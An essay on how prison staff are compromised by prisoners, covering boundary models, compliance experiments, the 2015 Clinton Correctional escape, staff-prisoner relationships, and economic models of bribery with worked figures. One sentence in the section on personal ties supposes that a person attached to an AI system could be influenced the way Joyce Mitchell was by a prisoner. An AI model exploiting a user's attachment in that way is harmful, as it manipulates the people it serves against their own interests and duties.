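Hamilton's Boundary Seesaw Model (2010) represents an officer's job as a seesaw with care at one end and control at the other. The officer tries to stay near the pivot but can err in either direction. The model includes terms for departures of different sizes.

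| Departure | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary shift | The officer treats one prisoner a little differently | Relaxing a rule, using a nickname |
| Boundary crossing | The officer singles a prisoner out for special attention, whether kind or harsh | Repeated help for one prisoner, or repeated punishment |
| Boundary violation | The officer exploits or abuses the prisoner, or breaches security | A sexual relationship, smuggling, letting a prisoner into a forbidden area |

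The model is useful because it covers harshness as well as kindness and helps people discuss a small departure without accusing anyone of corruption. It doesn't estimate how likely a shift is to become a crossing, or a crossing to become a violation.

Sharing a sandwich with a colleague is ordinary good manners, but if an officer shares one with a prisoner in a prison that forbids it, other prisoners may resent the favouritism, and the one who ate it can threaten to report him. So could anyone who saw the exchange, which means the officer can't be sure who has leverage over him. He may only have wanted to be kind to someone who was hungry or miserable, and the kindness is real even if the prisoner later uses it against him.

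Many American trainers teach a more sinister version of the story. In *Games Criminals Play* (1981), Bud Allen and Diana Bosta describe a "set-up" in which prisoners study the staff, pick a likely target, test that person with small requests and finally use a rule the person has broken as leverage to demand contraband. Cornelius, who worked in a county jail for more than 27 years, describes a similar progression from flattery to friendship to favours in *Inmate-Staff Relationships and Escapes from Custody*. Cornelius warns staff that prisoners who try to befriend them probably have a hidden agenda.

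The evidence that deliberate set-ups are a general pattern is weak. It comes mostly from practitioners' experience and stories about staff who were compromised, with no count of the friendly prisoners who never asked for anything or the officers who said no. A disgraced officer also has a reason to describe the prisoner as a brilliant manipulator. In Sykes's account, the prisoner need not have planned anything. He may have wanted only the newspaper he asked for and noticed the leverage later. Both versions probably happen. An officer can't tell them apart at the start, which supports the trainers' caution but doesn't make their account of prisoners' motives accurate.

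### Experiments on gradual steps

Small favours might lead to large ones even without a threat, because people may grow used to saying yes. In the classic test, *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Freedman and Fraser telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked each to let five or six men spend two hours in her home listing her household products. Of 36 women who received only this request, 22% agreed, compared with 53% of another 36 who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier.

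In a second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked residents to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving on their front lawns. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a small sign about safe driving two weeks before. Even among people who had only signed a petition about keeping California beautiful, about 47% agreed. A different person made the second request each time, so the residents weren't repaying or pleasing the first one. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to something small begin to see themselves as the sort of person who does such things.

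Later studies found a much smaller effect. Beaman and colleagues (1983), in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research*, pooled the results and judged the effect weak at best. Nearly half of the studies had found no effect or the opposite one. The requests were also harmless. Agreeing to a lawn sign doesn't require anyone to betray an employer, so the results are little help in predicting whether an officer who brings in food would later smuggle in a blade.

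In one experiment from *The Slippery Slope* (Welsh and colleagues, 2015), volunteers solved problems and reported their own scores, so they could cheat for money. One group could gain 25 cents a problem in the first round, a dollar in the second and $2.50 in the third. Another group had nothing to gain until the third round, when the rate was also $2.50. People in the gradual group were about twice as likely to cheat in that last round. Welsh and colleagues attribute the difference to rationalisation, since someone who has already excused a small lie needs only a slightly bigger excuse for the next.

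In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, Köbis and colleagues (2017) found that people were more likely to commit severe corruption abruptly than gradually. Across four experiments, participants who could commit a severely corrupt act immediately did so more often than those who first had the chance to commit a minor one. The payoffs were the same, so money can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that people find it easier to excuse a single serious act than to keep justifying a series of acts.

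The two sets of experiments used different tasks, and it isn't clear which is closer to a prison, so they don't justify concluding that small steps usually make people more willing to take large ones. They also leave out the threat of exposure, because no participant faced a partner who remembered the earlier cheating and could report it to an employer. That threat could trap an officer who had done a series of small favours, even if his conscience were as strict as on his first day.

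### The escape from Clinton Correctional Facility

On the night of 5 June 2015, two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from a maximum-security prison in Dannemora, New York, through a manhole in the street. They had cut through the backs of their cells, climbed down the catwalks behind and gone through tunnels and a steam pipe. A Border Patrol agent shot and killed Matt three weeks later, and a state trooper shot and captured Sweat two days after that. The state's Inspector General, Catherine Leahy Scott, questioned more than 170 witnesses and published a report a year after the escape. In her main conclusion, quoted in Courthouse News' *Watchdog Slams Officials for NY Prison Escape*, she blamed "longstanding, systemic failures in management and oversight".

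Two employees had helped the men in very different ways. Gene Palmer was a uniformed officer with 27 years of service. Joyce Mitchell was a civilian who supervised prisoners in the tailor shop, where both men had worked.

Clinton already ran partly on privileges. Prisoners could cook outdoors in its North Yard, and Peter Light, a former guard who became the prison's historian, said in North Country Public Radio's *Inside Clinton Correctional* (2015) that the custom grew into a way for the guards to control things. Matt and Sweat lived on an "honor block", where well-behaved prisoners could cook and do their laundry. In a radio interview in 2000, Palmer described another method of control, a "rat system" that relied on informing and suppressed a lot of trouble. Keneally recalled the interview after Palmer's arrest, in *What New York Prison Guard Said About Life Behind Bars* (2015).

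#### The officer who traded favours

Palmer's dealings with Matt look like the reciprocity Sykes described. According to ABC News' *Corrections Officer Gene Palmer Gave Prison Escapees Paint and Tools*, which drew on court documents, Matt gave Palmer elaborate paintings and information about other prisoners' offences. In return, Palmer supplied paint and brushes, arranged for prisoners to move around, delivered meat and let Sweat work on electrical boxes so that the men could cook better in their cells. Palmer gained personally from this exchange, but the information also helped him do his job.

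The favours grew over time. Palmer said he had bought paint for Sweat at a craft shop about two years before the escape. Between November 2014 and June 2015, according to the criminal complaint, he provided a screwdriver and needle-nose pliers on four occasions. Sweat reached the electrical boxes from the catwalk behind the cells, which he and Matt later climbed through. Palmer said he had allowed it because Matt asked "and I was doing him a favor". A request for better wiring seems small when it comes from someone the prison already allows to cook in his cell, which may be why it didn't alarm such an experienced officer.

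On 29 May, a week before the escape, Mitchell gave Palmer a cloth bag for Matt containing frozen hamburger meat and two tubes of paint. Palmer delivered it the next day. Mitchell had hidden hacksaw blades and other tools in the meat. Both said Palmer did not know, and the local prosecutor saw no reason to think he had knowingly helped the escape, according to The Columbian's *Arrested guard denies knowing about inmates' plot* (2015).

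Palmer knew he was breaking the rules. After the escape he burned some of Matt's paintings and buried others in the woods. This shows that he understood how they would look to an investigator, though not that he had known about the plan. He apparently believed his small defections were harmless, but his willingness to carry things without looking made him useful to someone with a much more dangerous purpose. He pleaded guilty to promoting prison contraband and official misconduct, and served four months of a six-month jail sentence.

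Matt could have reported Palmer at any time, but ABC News's account of the court documents mentions no threat. Matt didn't need to make one, because Palmer kept agreeing to his requests.

#### The supervisor who became involved

Mitchell said she felt that her husband, who also worked at the prison, no longer loved her, and that the two men flattered her. In *Prison Worker Joyce Mitchell Claims Sexual Abuse by Jailbreak Inmate* (Fowler, 2015), she describes bringing them cookies and brownies and worrying that someone would catch her. Officers at the entrance were supposed to check bags, but nobody stopped her, so she had already carried baked goods through the gate unchecked before she brought in a tool. The Inspector General later confirmed that front-gate officers had failed to search employees on their way in (WAMC, *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape*, 2016).

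The requests became more serious. Bustle's *Joyce Mitchell's Prison Escape Story Is Just a Sad Tale*, which summarises reporting by the *New York Times*, reports that Mitchell contacted Matt's daughter for him, then gave him glasses with lights attached, a screwdriver bit and finally hacksaw blades. Charles Guess, the police major who led the manhunt, told the television network A&E that the men had cultivated Mitchell for many months before they mentioned escaping.

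Mitchell's managers had some warning before the escape. Officials looked into a suspected relationship between her and Sweat, found too little evidence to act on, and moved him out of her shop. She then had Matt carry notes and intimate photographs to Sweat. The Inspector General found that officials had failed to act on documented allegations about the pair, and that Mitchell had openly ignored her supervisors.

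Mitchell has given more than one explanation for what she did. In statements to investigators, quoted in The Journal's *Prison worker helped inmates escape after getting "caught up in the fantasy"*, she said that she enjoyed the attention and "the thought of a different life", and that she had kept quiet about a forced kiss from Matt because she was afraid for her husband. After pleading guilty, she put much more weight on fear. She told a television interviewer that she had first refused to bring tools and gave in only when Matt threatened to hurt her husband. At a 2019 parole hearing, according to Goodwin's *Joyce Mitchell*, she said that Matt had also threatened her son and brother.

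The sexual relationships are equally disputed. The Inspector General concluded that Mitchell had improper sexual relationships with both men. She told investigators that she had performed sex acts with Matt out of fear, later described an assault by him, and told the parole board that she had never had sex with either man. She had reasons to minimise her part each time, but Matt was violent and the threats may well have been real. She could have felt both attraction and fear, perhaps at different times.

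The dates raise further doubts about Mitchell's version. Prosecutors said that she handed over hacksaw blades and other tools on 1 May. The Inspector General found that a search of Matt's cell on 21 March had missed a hole of about 18 by 14 inches in the rear wall. Somebody must therefore have supplied cutting tools by 21 March, almost six weeks before the date in the charge. Virtanen (2016), in *Upstate prison escapees had plans to go to Mexico*, reports that the men cut through their cells with tools that a tailor shop employee had smuggled in, which suggests that Mitchell began earlier. Any tools in the meat that Palmer delivered on 30 May also came far too late to have been used to cut the hole in Matt's cell.

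#### What each of them knew

Palmer knew about the favours, but no one has shown that he knew about the escape. Mitchell knew about the plan and had agreed to wait for the men in her car. She told the parole board that they had kept her informed as they cut their way out. She received a sentence of up to seven years.

Other staff could have stopped the escape without suspecting either of them. Sweat spent about 85 nights out of his cell exploring the tunnels. Officers should have made more than 400 bed checks in that time, and the Inspector General concluded that any one, properly done, would have revealed his absence. The missed or careless checks were mostly lapses, as far as anyone can tell, but they allowed both kinds of defection to do damage for months. It is hard to say how unusual Palmer's trading was, because many of his colleagues were reluctant to talk. The Vermont newspaper Seven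 Days reports that several officers refused to cooperate with the investigation even after the state granted them immunity.

Neither employee fits the last step of the favour-to-leverage sequence very well. Palmer's favours continued without any recorded threat, and the threats Mitchell described were of violence, which would have frightened her even if she had never broken a rule. But her earlier smuggling made it much harder for her to ask for help. On the day of the escape, Matt raised his fist to signal that they would leave that night. Mitchell went home with a tight chest and was in hospital the next morning. She says she never intended to meet the men, but she also did not warn the prison, which would have required her to explain how she knew about the escape.

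## Personal ties between staff and the people they guard

Gene Palmer got paintings and information in return for his favours at Clinton, but Joyce Mitchell had a more personal reason for hers. *Professional Boundaries in Corrections* (Cooke, Hall and colleagues, 2019) quotes her telling investigators that she cared more about David Sweat than about Richard Matt and pictured a future with Sweat. Sweat said he wrote her love notes only to "placate her". Her feelings influenced what she was willing to do even if he didn't share them, and someone who had grown attached to an AI system could be influenced in the same way.

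Unlike a bribe, attachment to a prisoner changes what a guard wants. Suppose a prisoner offers an officer £500 to bring in a phone. The officer may still think the wing would be better off without it, and has no reason to smuggle once the money stops. An officer who has fallen in love with the prisoner wants him to have the phone, because she wants to talk to him at night. Nobody has to pay her, and she may suggest it herself. She also has a reason to search his cell badly, since finding something would hurt him. A higher salary would give her more to lose, but it wouldn't make her care about him any less.

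Besides romantic attachment, an officer may feel pity or friendship for a prisoner. Herbig's coders found a related motive, ingratiation, among American spies. Prison researchers use the term *inappropriate relationship* for a personal tie between staff and prisoners, or prisoners' families, that could endanger security or compromise the employee. The term also covers business dealings, which are closer to bribery.

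### How attachment forms at work

Prison safety depends on respectful relationships between staff and prisoners as well as on locks and high walls, according to *What aspects of staff, prisoner and systemic attributes …* (Evans, Smyth and Worthington, 2025), a review of research on sexual relationships between staff and prisoners. Staff therefore have to spend long periods with prisoners and look after them as well as control them. Keeping the two groups apart would remove the main condition for attachment, but the prison would also lose one of its best ways of keeping order.

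Because the job involves caring for prisoners, the early stages of a personal tie are hard to recognise. An officer who sits for half an hour with a prisoner whose mother has died is doing good work, but the visit would look the same to a colleague if the officer had started to look forward to the prisoner's company.

Cooke and colleagues, who are psychiatrists, compare prison officers with therapists, whose profession has long worried about getting too close to patients. Therapists and patients can usually choose whether to keep meeting, but officers and prisoners have to share a building, sometimes for years. They also have more physical contact, because officers search and restrain prisoners. Both groups endure some of the same hardships, which Evans and colleagues suggest are hard to describe to family at home. An officer may come to feel that the prisoners understand the job better than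 anyone outside does.

Isolation from colleagues seems to add to the risk. One study reviewed by Evans and colleagues described staff whose long hours left so little time for a social life that prisoners became a "surrogate family". Another explanation, which Cooke and colleagues take from research on officers' pay, is that people who feel undervalued at work feel closer to those who are even worse off. An isolated officer also has nobody to point out that she is spending a lot of time at one prisoner's cell. But a secret relationship could also cause the isolation, because it gives an officer good reason to avoid colleagues.

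Prisoners have plenty of time to notice which staff are unhappy. Cooke and colleagues summarise research by Salter on prisoners who had seduced several members of staff. These men listened to staff conversations while pretending not to be interested, and looked for officers who seemed frightened, unusually relaxed or unusually strict. They also wanted to know about failing marriages and money problems. Once they had picked an officer, they offered praise or protection so that the officer would feel obliged to give something back. Salter's account shows that some prisoners work this way, but it can't show how many do, because prisoners who have seduced several members of staff are not typical.

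### Disciplinary files from Texas

The most influential study of these relationships is *Fatal Attraction* (2001), by Marquart, Barnhill and Balshaw-Biddle. They read the personnel files of 508 security staff whom the Texas prison system had disciplined between January 1995 and December 1998. All had broken a rule against personal relationships with prisoners or their families that could endanger security or make the employee less effective. The researchers also interviewed 12 supervisors.

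The cases fell into four groups. In rescues, an employee felt sorry for a prisoner and broke a rule to help him. In cases of naivety or accident, the employee had not understood that the relationship was supposed to stay professional. "Lovesick" employees wanted romance, and predators manipulated prisoners for their own gain. Lovesickness was the most common and mostly involved women. The men who had sexual contact with prisoners tended to be predators.

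Most of the relationships developed over weeks or months. According to Evans and colleagues, the most important change in the Texas cases was that the employee began to see the prisoner as a person who just happened to be in prison. Once an officer thinks this way, the prisoner's criminal record no longer seems relevant, and a rule against being friendly with him can seem pointless or cruel. Many of the lovesick staff had troubles of their own, such as a separation, a violent partner or children who had recently left home.

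Many of these cases never became sexual. In the naive or accidental situations, over 80% of the violations were things like friendship, overfamiliarity or romance without sex, and 2% were sexual acts. Some of the lovesick relationships never became sexual either. An institution that checks only for sexual acts would miss many officers whose loyalties have already begun to shift.

Personnel files contain what an employer needed to justify a punishment, and the 12 supervisors were judging people who had embarrassed their prisons. Evans and colleagues point out that almost all the evidence about the employees' private troubles comes from this one study. Like the spy databases, the files lack a comparison group, so they can't show how much a divorce raises the risk. The study also included no interviews with the prisoners.

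### What the prisoners said

For *Prison Guard Predators* (2003), Worley, Marquart and Mullings interviewed 32 prisoners whom the authorities had investigated for relationships with staff. They called these prisoners "turners" and divided them into three types.

*Heartbreakers* worked alone and wanted an emotional bond, which they might build slowly. One method was a touching "game" that tested how the employee would react. *Hell-raisers* enjoyed the scandal and the embarrassment it caused the prison, and were more likely than the others to pursue staff who were not officers. *Exploiters*, who made up most of the 32, wanted contraband and standing in the prison economy. They often had help from other prisoners, gave the employee presents or did favours, and later threatened to report the employee for accepting them.

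An exploiter uses both an officer's attachment to him and the leverage he gains from the favours she does him. At first she says yes because she likes him. If she later wants to stop, he can threaten to expose her, so leaving might be no easier even if her feelings have faded completely.

The interviews are the best evidence that some prisoners set out to manipulate staff, but there are reasons to be cautious. The men had already come under investigation, and a prisoner can gain status by seducing an officer, so some may have exaggerated their skill. Some also said that women who work in prisons are looking for a man, which is better evidence of the prisoners' attitudes than of what the women want. Evans and colleagues also question the accuracy of the record, because the interviewers took notes by hand. *Preventing Fatal Attractions* (Worley, Tewksbury and Frantzen, 2010) also draws on interviews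 with 32 such prisoners in a southern American prison system. These were probably the same men, so it would be unwise to count the two papers as separate support.

Later reviewers have found little evidence from elsewhere. Evans and colleagues found 12 usable studies among 783 search results, and all 12 were American. Kelly and Potter (2023), in *Professional boundary violations in prisons*, covered violations of every kind and found 20 studies published between 2001 and 2022. They concluded that weaknesses in design, sampling and measurement limit how far the findings apply. They also found no comprehensive questionnaire for asking staff about their own violations, so researchers still rely heavily on cases in which staff were caught.

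### Relationships and contraband

Attachment matters to a prison's security partly because it can lead to smuggling. In *Staff as a Conduit for Contraband*, Peterson and Kim (2024) used data on 301 prisons in six American states to test whether inappropriate relationships, financial gain, and a lack of accountability and oversight at work helped explain how many drugs and phones a prison had. Using a regression suited to counts and controlling for other differences between the prisons, they found modest support for each explanation.

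This sample is much broader than one state's disciplinary files, but the study compares prisons rather than people. Careless management could lead to both more relationships and more phones in a prison, even if the officers in the relationships brought in none of the phones. The evidence on money is weaker still, because Peterson and Kim used the average salary for each state. That gave them at most six different values for pay, and states differ in many other ways.

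Bone and Sweeting (2025), in *Understanding the Nature and Prevalence of Sexual Misconduct …*, analysed 25 closed cases in which the courts had dealt with a member of staff and there was evidence of sexual behaviour, which could include explicit messages. In 15 of these cases, the staff member had also done something else corrupt. The most common other offence, in eight cases, was failing to report an illicit phone, and four people had brought a phone in. None of the files contained proof of drug smuggling. Bone and Sweeting conclude that the phones seemed to keep the relationships going, which fits the idea that these staff wanted contact more than profit.

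### Two English cases and the official count

In May 2025 a court sentenced Kerri Pegg, a former prison governor, to nine years for misconduct in public office. According to The Guardian's *Low morale and manipulation* (2025), she began a relationship with Anthony Saunderson, a convicted drugs boss, as he neared the end of a ten-year sentence at Kirkham prison in Lancashire. People in the service once saw her as a "rising star". Her case shows that senior staff, and not only naive new recruits, form these relationships.

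The two officers at Buckley Hall, a prison in Rochdale, were much more junior. *Prison guards sent Moonpig cards to dangerous drug-dealing inmates* (Bardsley and Care, 2026), a court report for WalesOnline, describes how Jai Gascoyne and Elle Walton became involved with two brothers, Dil and Haq Nawaz, who were serving long sentences for drug dealing. The women sent them cards, and Gascoyne bought matching jewellery for herself and Dil. The relationships were not sexual and the women smuggled no contraband for the brothers, but they did receive money from the brothers' associates. In August 2026 a judge jailed Gascoyne for 16 months and Walton for 13.

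Both women had taken training on corruption and on the consequences of getting involved with prisoners, and Walton had mentioned during one session that wrongdoing could lead to prison. In messages about their plans to marry, Gascoyne and Dil Nawaz reasoned that the prison could do nothing, and that it was "not like she's bringing drugs in". They were wrong about the law. Someone who thinks of corruption as smuggling may not see a Valentine's card as corrupt, even after a course that explained why it is.

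Investigators found Walton only because they searched Gascoyne's phone. Without her friend's mistakes, she might not have appeared in any statistics.

The Ministry of Justice counted 43 officers under investigation for such relationships in 2019/20 and 49 in 2023/24, a rise that could be due to chance alone. The figures include support grades but apparently not governors, teachers or nurses, so they would probably omit a case like Pegg's. An investigation also doesn't establish that anything happened. In 2017/18, according to Evans and colleagues, only 12 prison staff faced disciplinary action over a relationship with a prisoner or former prisoner.

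Frow-Jones thinks the figures are the tip of the iceberg. John Podmore, a former governor of Belmarsh prison, used the same phrase to the Guardian about corruption cases in general. Many relationships very likely go undetected, but nobody has measured how many.

### Who manipulates whom

Public accounts of these cases usually describe a cunning prisoner targeting an inexperienced guard, as in the Telegraph's 2026 headline *Prison sex scandals almost triple as inmates target new guards*. An official of the prison officers' union told the Guardian that new staff get no time to learn how to build relationships with prisoners without being manipulated. Judges sometimes agree. The judge who jailed Katie Evans, a 26-year-old officer, for 21 months said that an experienced criminal had manipulated her.

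Prisoners can gain power over staff even though the staff hold the keys. Cooke and colleagues describe Tavon White, a gang leader in a Baltimore jail who fathered children with four officers and boasted, "This is my jail." His gang made about $16,000 a month from contraband, with help from both male and female staff.

Officers decide many things in a prisoner's life, including how much protection the prisoner gets from other prisoners. In several of the studies that Evans and colleagues reviewed, prisoners said they had agreed to sexual contact because they feared what staff would do if they refused, or because they needed protection. Staff picked out people with addictions, mental illness or a history of abuse. Under American federal law, a prisoner's consent is never a defence for the employee, because staff control so much of prisoners' lives.

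Some staff are predators. David Whitfield, an officer at a women's prison in the north of England, demanded sexual favours from 12 vulnerable prisoners, and a court jailed him for six years in 2021. His case is very different from that of a lonely officer who falls for a charming inmate, but a table of "inappropriate relationships" might count them together.

In three of the 25 British cases, Bone and Sweeting found a suggestion that the prisoner had manipulated the member of staff. In another three, they found evidence that the member of staff had coerced or manipulated the prisoner. The other 19 files mentioned neither. Seventeen of the relationships appeared to be emotional, and five employees said they had fallen in love. On this evidence, prisoners manipulate some staff, but this is not typical. The evidence is weak, however, because the files varied in detail and contained very little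 from the prisoners. Bone and Sweeting suspect that staff coerced prisoners more often than the files show.

One of the three apparently manipulated employees had sent a prisoner an explicit image, and he threatened to show it to managers unless she smuggled parcels for him. This blackmail closely matches the exploiter type. But the study lists both prisoners linked to her as 17 years old, so they were children in the care of the institution that employed her, and she was responsible for their safety even while one of them was threatening her.

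The answer also depends on whom researchers ask. Worley and colleagues interviewed men under investigation for pursuing staff and found manipulators. Four of the 12 studies in Evans and colleagues' review drew their prisoners only from women's prisons, and these mostly describe staff abusing their power. Both findings can be true of the people studied. After an arrest, an officer has an obvious reason to emphasise being manipulated, while a prisoner may prefer to appear as a victim or a mastermind, depending on who is listening.

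Who started a relationship doesn't settle who is responsible for it. Cooke and colleagues argue that staff have a duty to avoid these relationships even when a prisoner manipulates them, which seems right. English courts can also punish the prisoner. The Nawaz brothers admitted encouraging the officers' misconduct, and each had a year added to his sentence.

### Sex, age and length of service

Frow-Jones's literature review lists the staff most at risk of wrongdoing as female, single, younger, less educated and inexperienced. That list draws partly on the Texas files, which show that staff who broke the rule were more likely to be women and that most did so within 36 months of starting work. Gascoyne and Walton also fit the description, since both were in their twenties and had less than three years' service when the relationships began.

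Opportunity may explain much of why 21 of the 25 staff were women. About 96% of prisoners in England and Wales are men, and all the relationships that Bone and Sweeting found were between a man and a woman. A heterosexual woman working in a men's prison meets hundreds of potential partners among the prisoners, while a heterosexual man in the same job meets almost none. We should therefore expect most of the staff in such cases to be women, even if men and women are equally likely to form a relationship when they get the chance.

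How over-represented women appear also depends on the measure. In American federal prisons, women made up about 27% of the staff and accounted for 30–39% of the allegations of sexual abuse and misconduct, according to a 2009 government report that Cooke and colleagues cite. Other American research, which Bone and Sweeting cite, puts women at 33% of the workforce but 66% of the staff involved in sexual misconduct. Someone who saw only the second set of figures would think that the problem was mainly about women.

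AP's *At least 360 Georgia prison guards have been arrested for contraband* reports that nearly eight in ten of the Georgia prison employees arrested for smuggling since 2018 were women, and that nearly half of those whose ages reporters could verify were 30 or younger. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, which carried out the investigation, describes the typical new officer there as a young woman with no experience in law enforcement. If the prisons hire mostly young women, that would probably explain why so many of the employees arrested are young women.

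Length of service has the same problem. Podmore told the Guardian that Five Wells, a private prison in Northamptonshire, hired 750 officers in its first year or so and had 200 left two years later. In such a prison, officers in their first three years of service would commit most violations even if the risk stayed the same throughout an officer's career, because so few stay longer. Inexperience may well matter, but showing that would require comparing violations with the number of officers at each career stage.

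Finally, someone has to suspect an officer before an investigation can begin. *Correctional officers and drug smuggling* (2026), based on interviews with 131 officers in western Canada, found that officers watch one another for signs of smuggling and rely on shared stories about what a "dirty" colleague is like. An officer who resembles the person in those stories will attract more attention than an equally corrupt colleague who doesn't. The bias can also work against men. Another Canadian study, cited by Bone and Sweeting, found that officers thought managers took allegations more seriously when they came from female prisoners about male staff.

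Friends can also protect an officer from suspicion. Nancy Gonzalez, a federal officer in New York, had a relationship with Ronell Wilson, a prisoner who had murdered two police detectives. Other prisoners tried to report it, but officers who had previously been involved with her blocked the reports, and the prisoners suffered retaliation. A well-connected officer's misconduct may therefore go unrecorded for much longer than that of a new recruit whom nobody knows.

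## When taking a bribe pays

Economic models of bribery best describe offenders who act only for money, such as a prison officer who smuggles in phones without any affection for the prisoners who pay. Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974) uses such a model to work out how much an institution must pay people such as police officers and auditors to keep them honest.

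Whether taking a bribe pays depends on the *job rent*, which is how much a person would lose by being dismissed and having to take their next best job. If an officer earns $6,000 a year more than she could elsewhere and expects to stay for ten years, her job rent is about $60,000, ignoring interest.

### The honesty condition

Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, a set of teaching slides from MIT, states the model in a few lines. An officer can refuse a bribe *b* and keep her job. If she accepts, there is a chance *p* that the institution finds out, in which case she loses both the job and the bribe. Otherwise she keeps both. Accepting therefore brings an expected gain of (1 − *p*)*b* and an expected loss of *pR*, where *R* is the job rent. Honesty pays when the loss is at least as large as the gain, which is the same as saying that

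*R* ≥ *b*(1 − *p*)/*p*

If the bribe is $5,000 and the chance of detection is 5%, the job rent must be at least 5,000 × 0.95/0.05, or $95,000, to make taking the bribe unprofitable on average. If the chance of detection is 10%, a rent of 5,000 × 0.90/0.10, or $45,000, is enough. An officer with a rent of $60,000 would therefore gain on average by taking the bribe at a 5% risk of detection, but lose at 10%.

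At a 5% risk the rent has to be 19 times the bribe, so a bribe that looks trivial compared with a career can still be tempting. Confiscating the bribe makes little difference. If the officer could keep the $5,000 after her dismissal, the required rents would rise only to $100,000 and $50,000.

Other punishments add to the loss, just as losing the rent does. At a 5% risk, the officer with a rent of $60,000 would refuse if she also faced a punishment she dreaded as much as losing $35,000. Most people would surely dread a year in prison more than that. So if officers in her position still take such bribes, either they think discovery is very unlikely or they aren't making this calculation. The model uses the officer's own estimate of the risk, which may be badly wrong.

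Higher pay might also deter bribery because, as Rasmusen (1992) suggested, people who earn more want extra money less. If so, a raise would help even if every rival employer matched it. In Becker and Stigler's model, a matched raise would not help, because a dismissed officer could get an equally good job.

### Paying for honesty

Paying every officer far more than the market rate is expensive, so Becker and Stigler proposed selling the job. A new officer would pay a fee equal to the required rent and earn it back through higher wages, making no more over her career than she could have made elsewhere. In theory, the institution could then cut its spending on audits almost to nothing and raise the fee to compensate. But Olken points out that an employer holding large fees has a reason to dismiss people without cause. Few applicants for prison work could afford a $45,000 fee, and those who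 borrowed the money would start the job in debt.

A corrupt officer's job is also worth more to her than her salary, because dismissal would end her future bribes. Olken describes research by Niehaus and Sukhtankar on an Indian employment programme in which officials put invented workers on the payroll. When one kind of project became more lucrative for the officials, they stole less from another kind, which Niehaus and Sukhtankar call the golden goose effect. The prospect of future bribes can make an official more careful today without making her honest.

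The risk of detection may also depend on how many colleagues are corrupt, since corrupt officers are unlikely to report one another. Suppose the risk is 10% when every officer on a wing is honest and falls in proportion to the share who are honest, so that it is 5% when half are corrupt. With a bribe of $5,000 and a rent of $60,000, honesty pays until about 23% of the officers are corrupt. Beyond that point, each new defection makes the next one safer, and corruption could spread until nearly everyone takes bribes. Olken uses a simpler version of this assumption to show that a temporary crackdown or pay rise can have permanent effects. If either brings the share of corrupt officers back below the tipping point, honesty pays again, even after the measure ends.

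### Three recent American cases

In August 2026, Paul Betancourt, an officer at the federal prison complex in Lompoc, California, and his wife Silvia pleaded guilty to smuggling goods to one prisoner. Sanders (2026), in *Lompoc Correctional Officer, Wife Plead Guilty to Smuggling Drugs to Inmate*, reports that Silvia collected the goods and the money from the prisoner's contacts and passed them to her husband. The goods included vape pens and Suboxone, a medicine for opioid addiction. Over five months the couple received $6,650, in payments of $100 to $1,500. They face up to five years in prison at their sentencing in January 2027.

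According to WSB-TV's *Former correctional officer took $80K to smuggle meth, phones into Georgia prison* (2026), Ashley Brown took over $80,000 between May and September 2022 to smuggle phones, methamphetamine and other drugs into a federal prison in Jesup, Georgia. Her accomplices distributed them through the prison's shop. Brown received four years in prison, and one of the two prisoners sentenced with her received six and a half.

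The largest of the three cases comes from Lee Correctional Institution in South Carolina, where prosecutors said that Lowanda Atkinson took more than $550,000. On 22 July 2026, she pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit honest services wire fraud, a federal charge that prosecutors often use against officials who take bribes. *Former SCDC Officer, Four Others Plead Guilty In $550K Prison Bribery Scheme* (Parrott, 2026) reports that two prisoners allegedly sold the goods to others and split the proceeds with her. One of them, Larry Williamson, had not entered a plea at that point.

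The table treats each scheme as a single bribe and gives the risk of detection at which it would have broken even. One column assumes the officer stood to lose a job rent of $60,000, and the other adds $500,000 for prison and disgrace. Both losses are invented, but using the same figures for all three cases makes the cases easier to compare.

| Case | Total bribes | Average per month | Break-even risk if only the job is at stake | Break-even risk with prison and disgrace |
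|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lompoc | $6,650 | $1,300 | 10% | 1% |
| Georgia | over $80,000 | $16,000 | 57% | 13% |
| South Carolina | over $550,000 | $9,500 | 90% | 50% |

On these assumptions, Atkinson could have put her chance of going to prison at about 50% and still have broken even. The Betancourts would have had to put theirs below 1%. But they took the money through Cash App, a payment service that keeps records, and they met or received payment from the prisoner or his contacts 13 times. It seems more likely that they never thought through the risk than that they believed it was so low.

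Atkinson's total is the largest because her scheme lasted so long. Her bribes ran from August 2018 to May 2023 (Wood, 2026, *Former SCDC Officer Accused Of Taking $550K In Bribes To Smuggle Contraband*), even though she, like Brown, took payments through ordinary phone apps. Brown took more per month, but investigators began looking into her after someone reported that prisoners were sending her money.

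Her post also made her unusually useful to prisoners. She had worked in the prison's contraband unit and then spent about ten years in its property room, where her duties included searching prisoners' property for contraband, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. A prisoner would reasonably pay more to the person who does the searching than to an officer who has to get past the search. Christine Livingston, who managed security operations at another South Carolina prison and was responsible for enforcing its contraband rules, also pleaded guilty in a bribery case (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of South Carolina, *Former SCDC Captain Pleads Guilty to $279,000 Bribery Conspiracy*). A promotion can raise the bribes an officer is offered by much more than it raises her job rent.

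Courts can't always recover the money. Atkinson spent some of hers on cosmetic surgery, which nobody can confiscate, and on a Lexus that cost $80,000, according to Monk's *Prosecutors* (2026). Not every officer who takes a bribe goes to prison, either. *BOP Correctional Officer Sentenced for Bribery*, from the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, records that James Lindley, a federal officer in South Carolina, received three years of probation in 2024 and had to forfeit $30,156. An officer who heard only about his case might think the punishment for bribery was fairly light.

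### Why a compromised guard gives in

An officer with a clean record who turns down a bribe loses only the bribe. But once a prisoner has gained leverage over an officer through a series of small favours, the officer risks losing his job if he refuses.

Suppose a prison dismisses anyone who brings in an unauthorised item, however small. An officer with a job rent of $60,000 has brought in a newspaper, and the prisoner who received it now demands a phone charger. The officer thinks that if he refuses, there is a 50% chance that the prisoner will report the newspaper, so the expected cost of refusing is $30,000. If he complies, he thinks there is a 10% chance that the prison will find out, so the expected cost is $6,000. Complying is $24,000 cheaper, even without a bribe.

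With a clean record but the same character and salary, the officer would have refused $5,000 to bring in the same charger at the same 10% risk, because his expected loss of $6,000 would have exceeded his expected gain of $4,500. If the prisoner demanded drugs instead, discovery would cost the officer much more than his job, but complying would still carry a smaller expected loss than refusing as long as discovery cost him less than $300,000.

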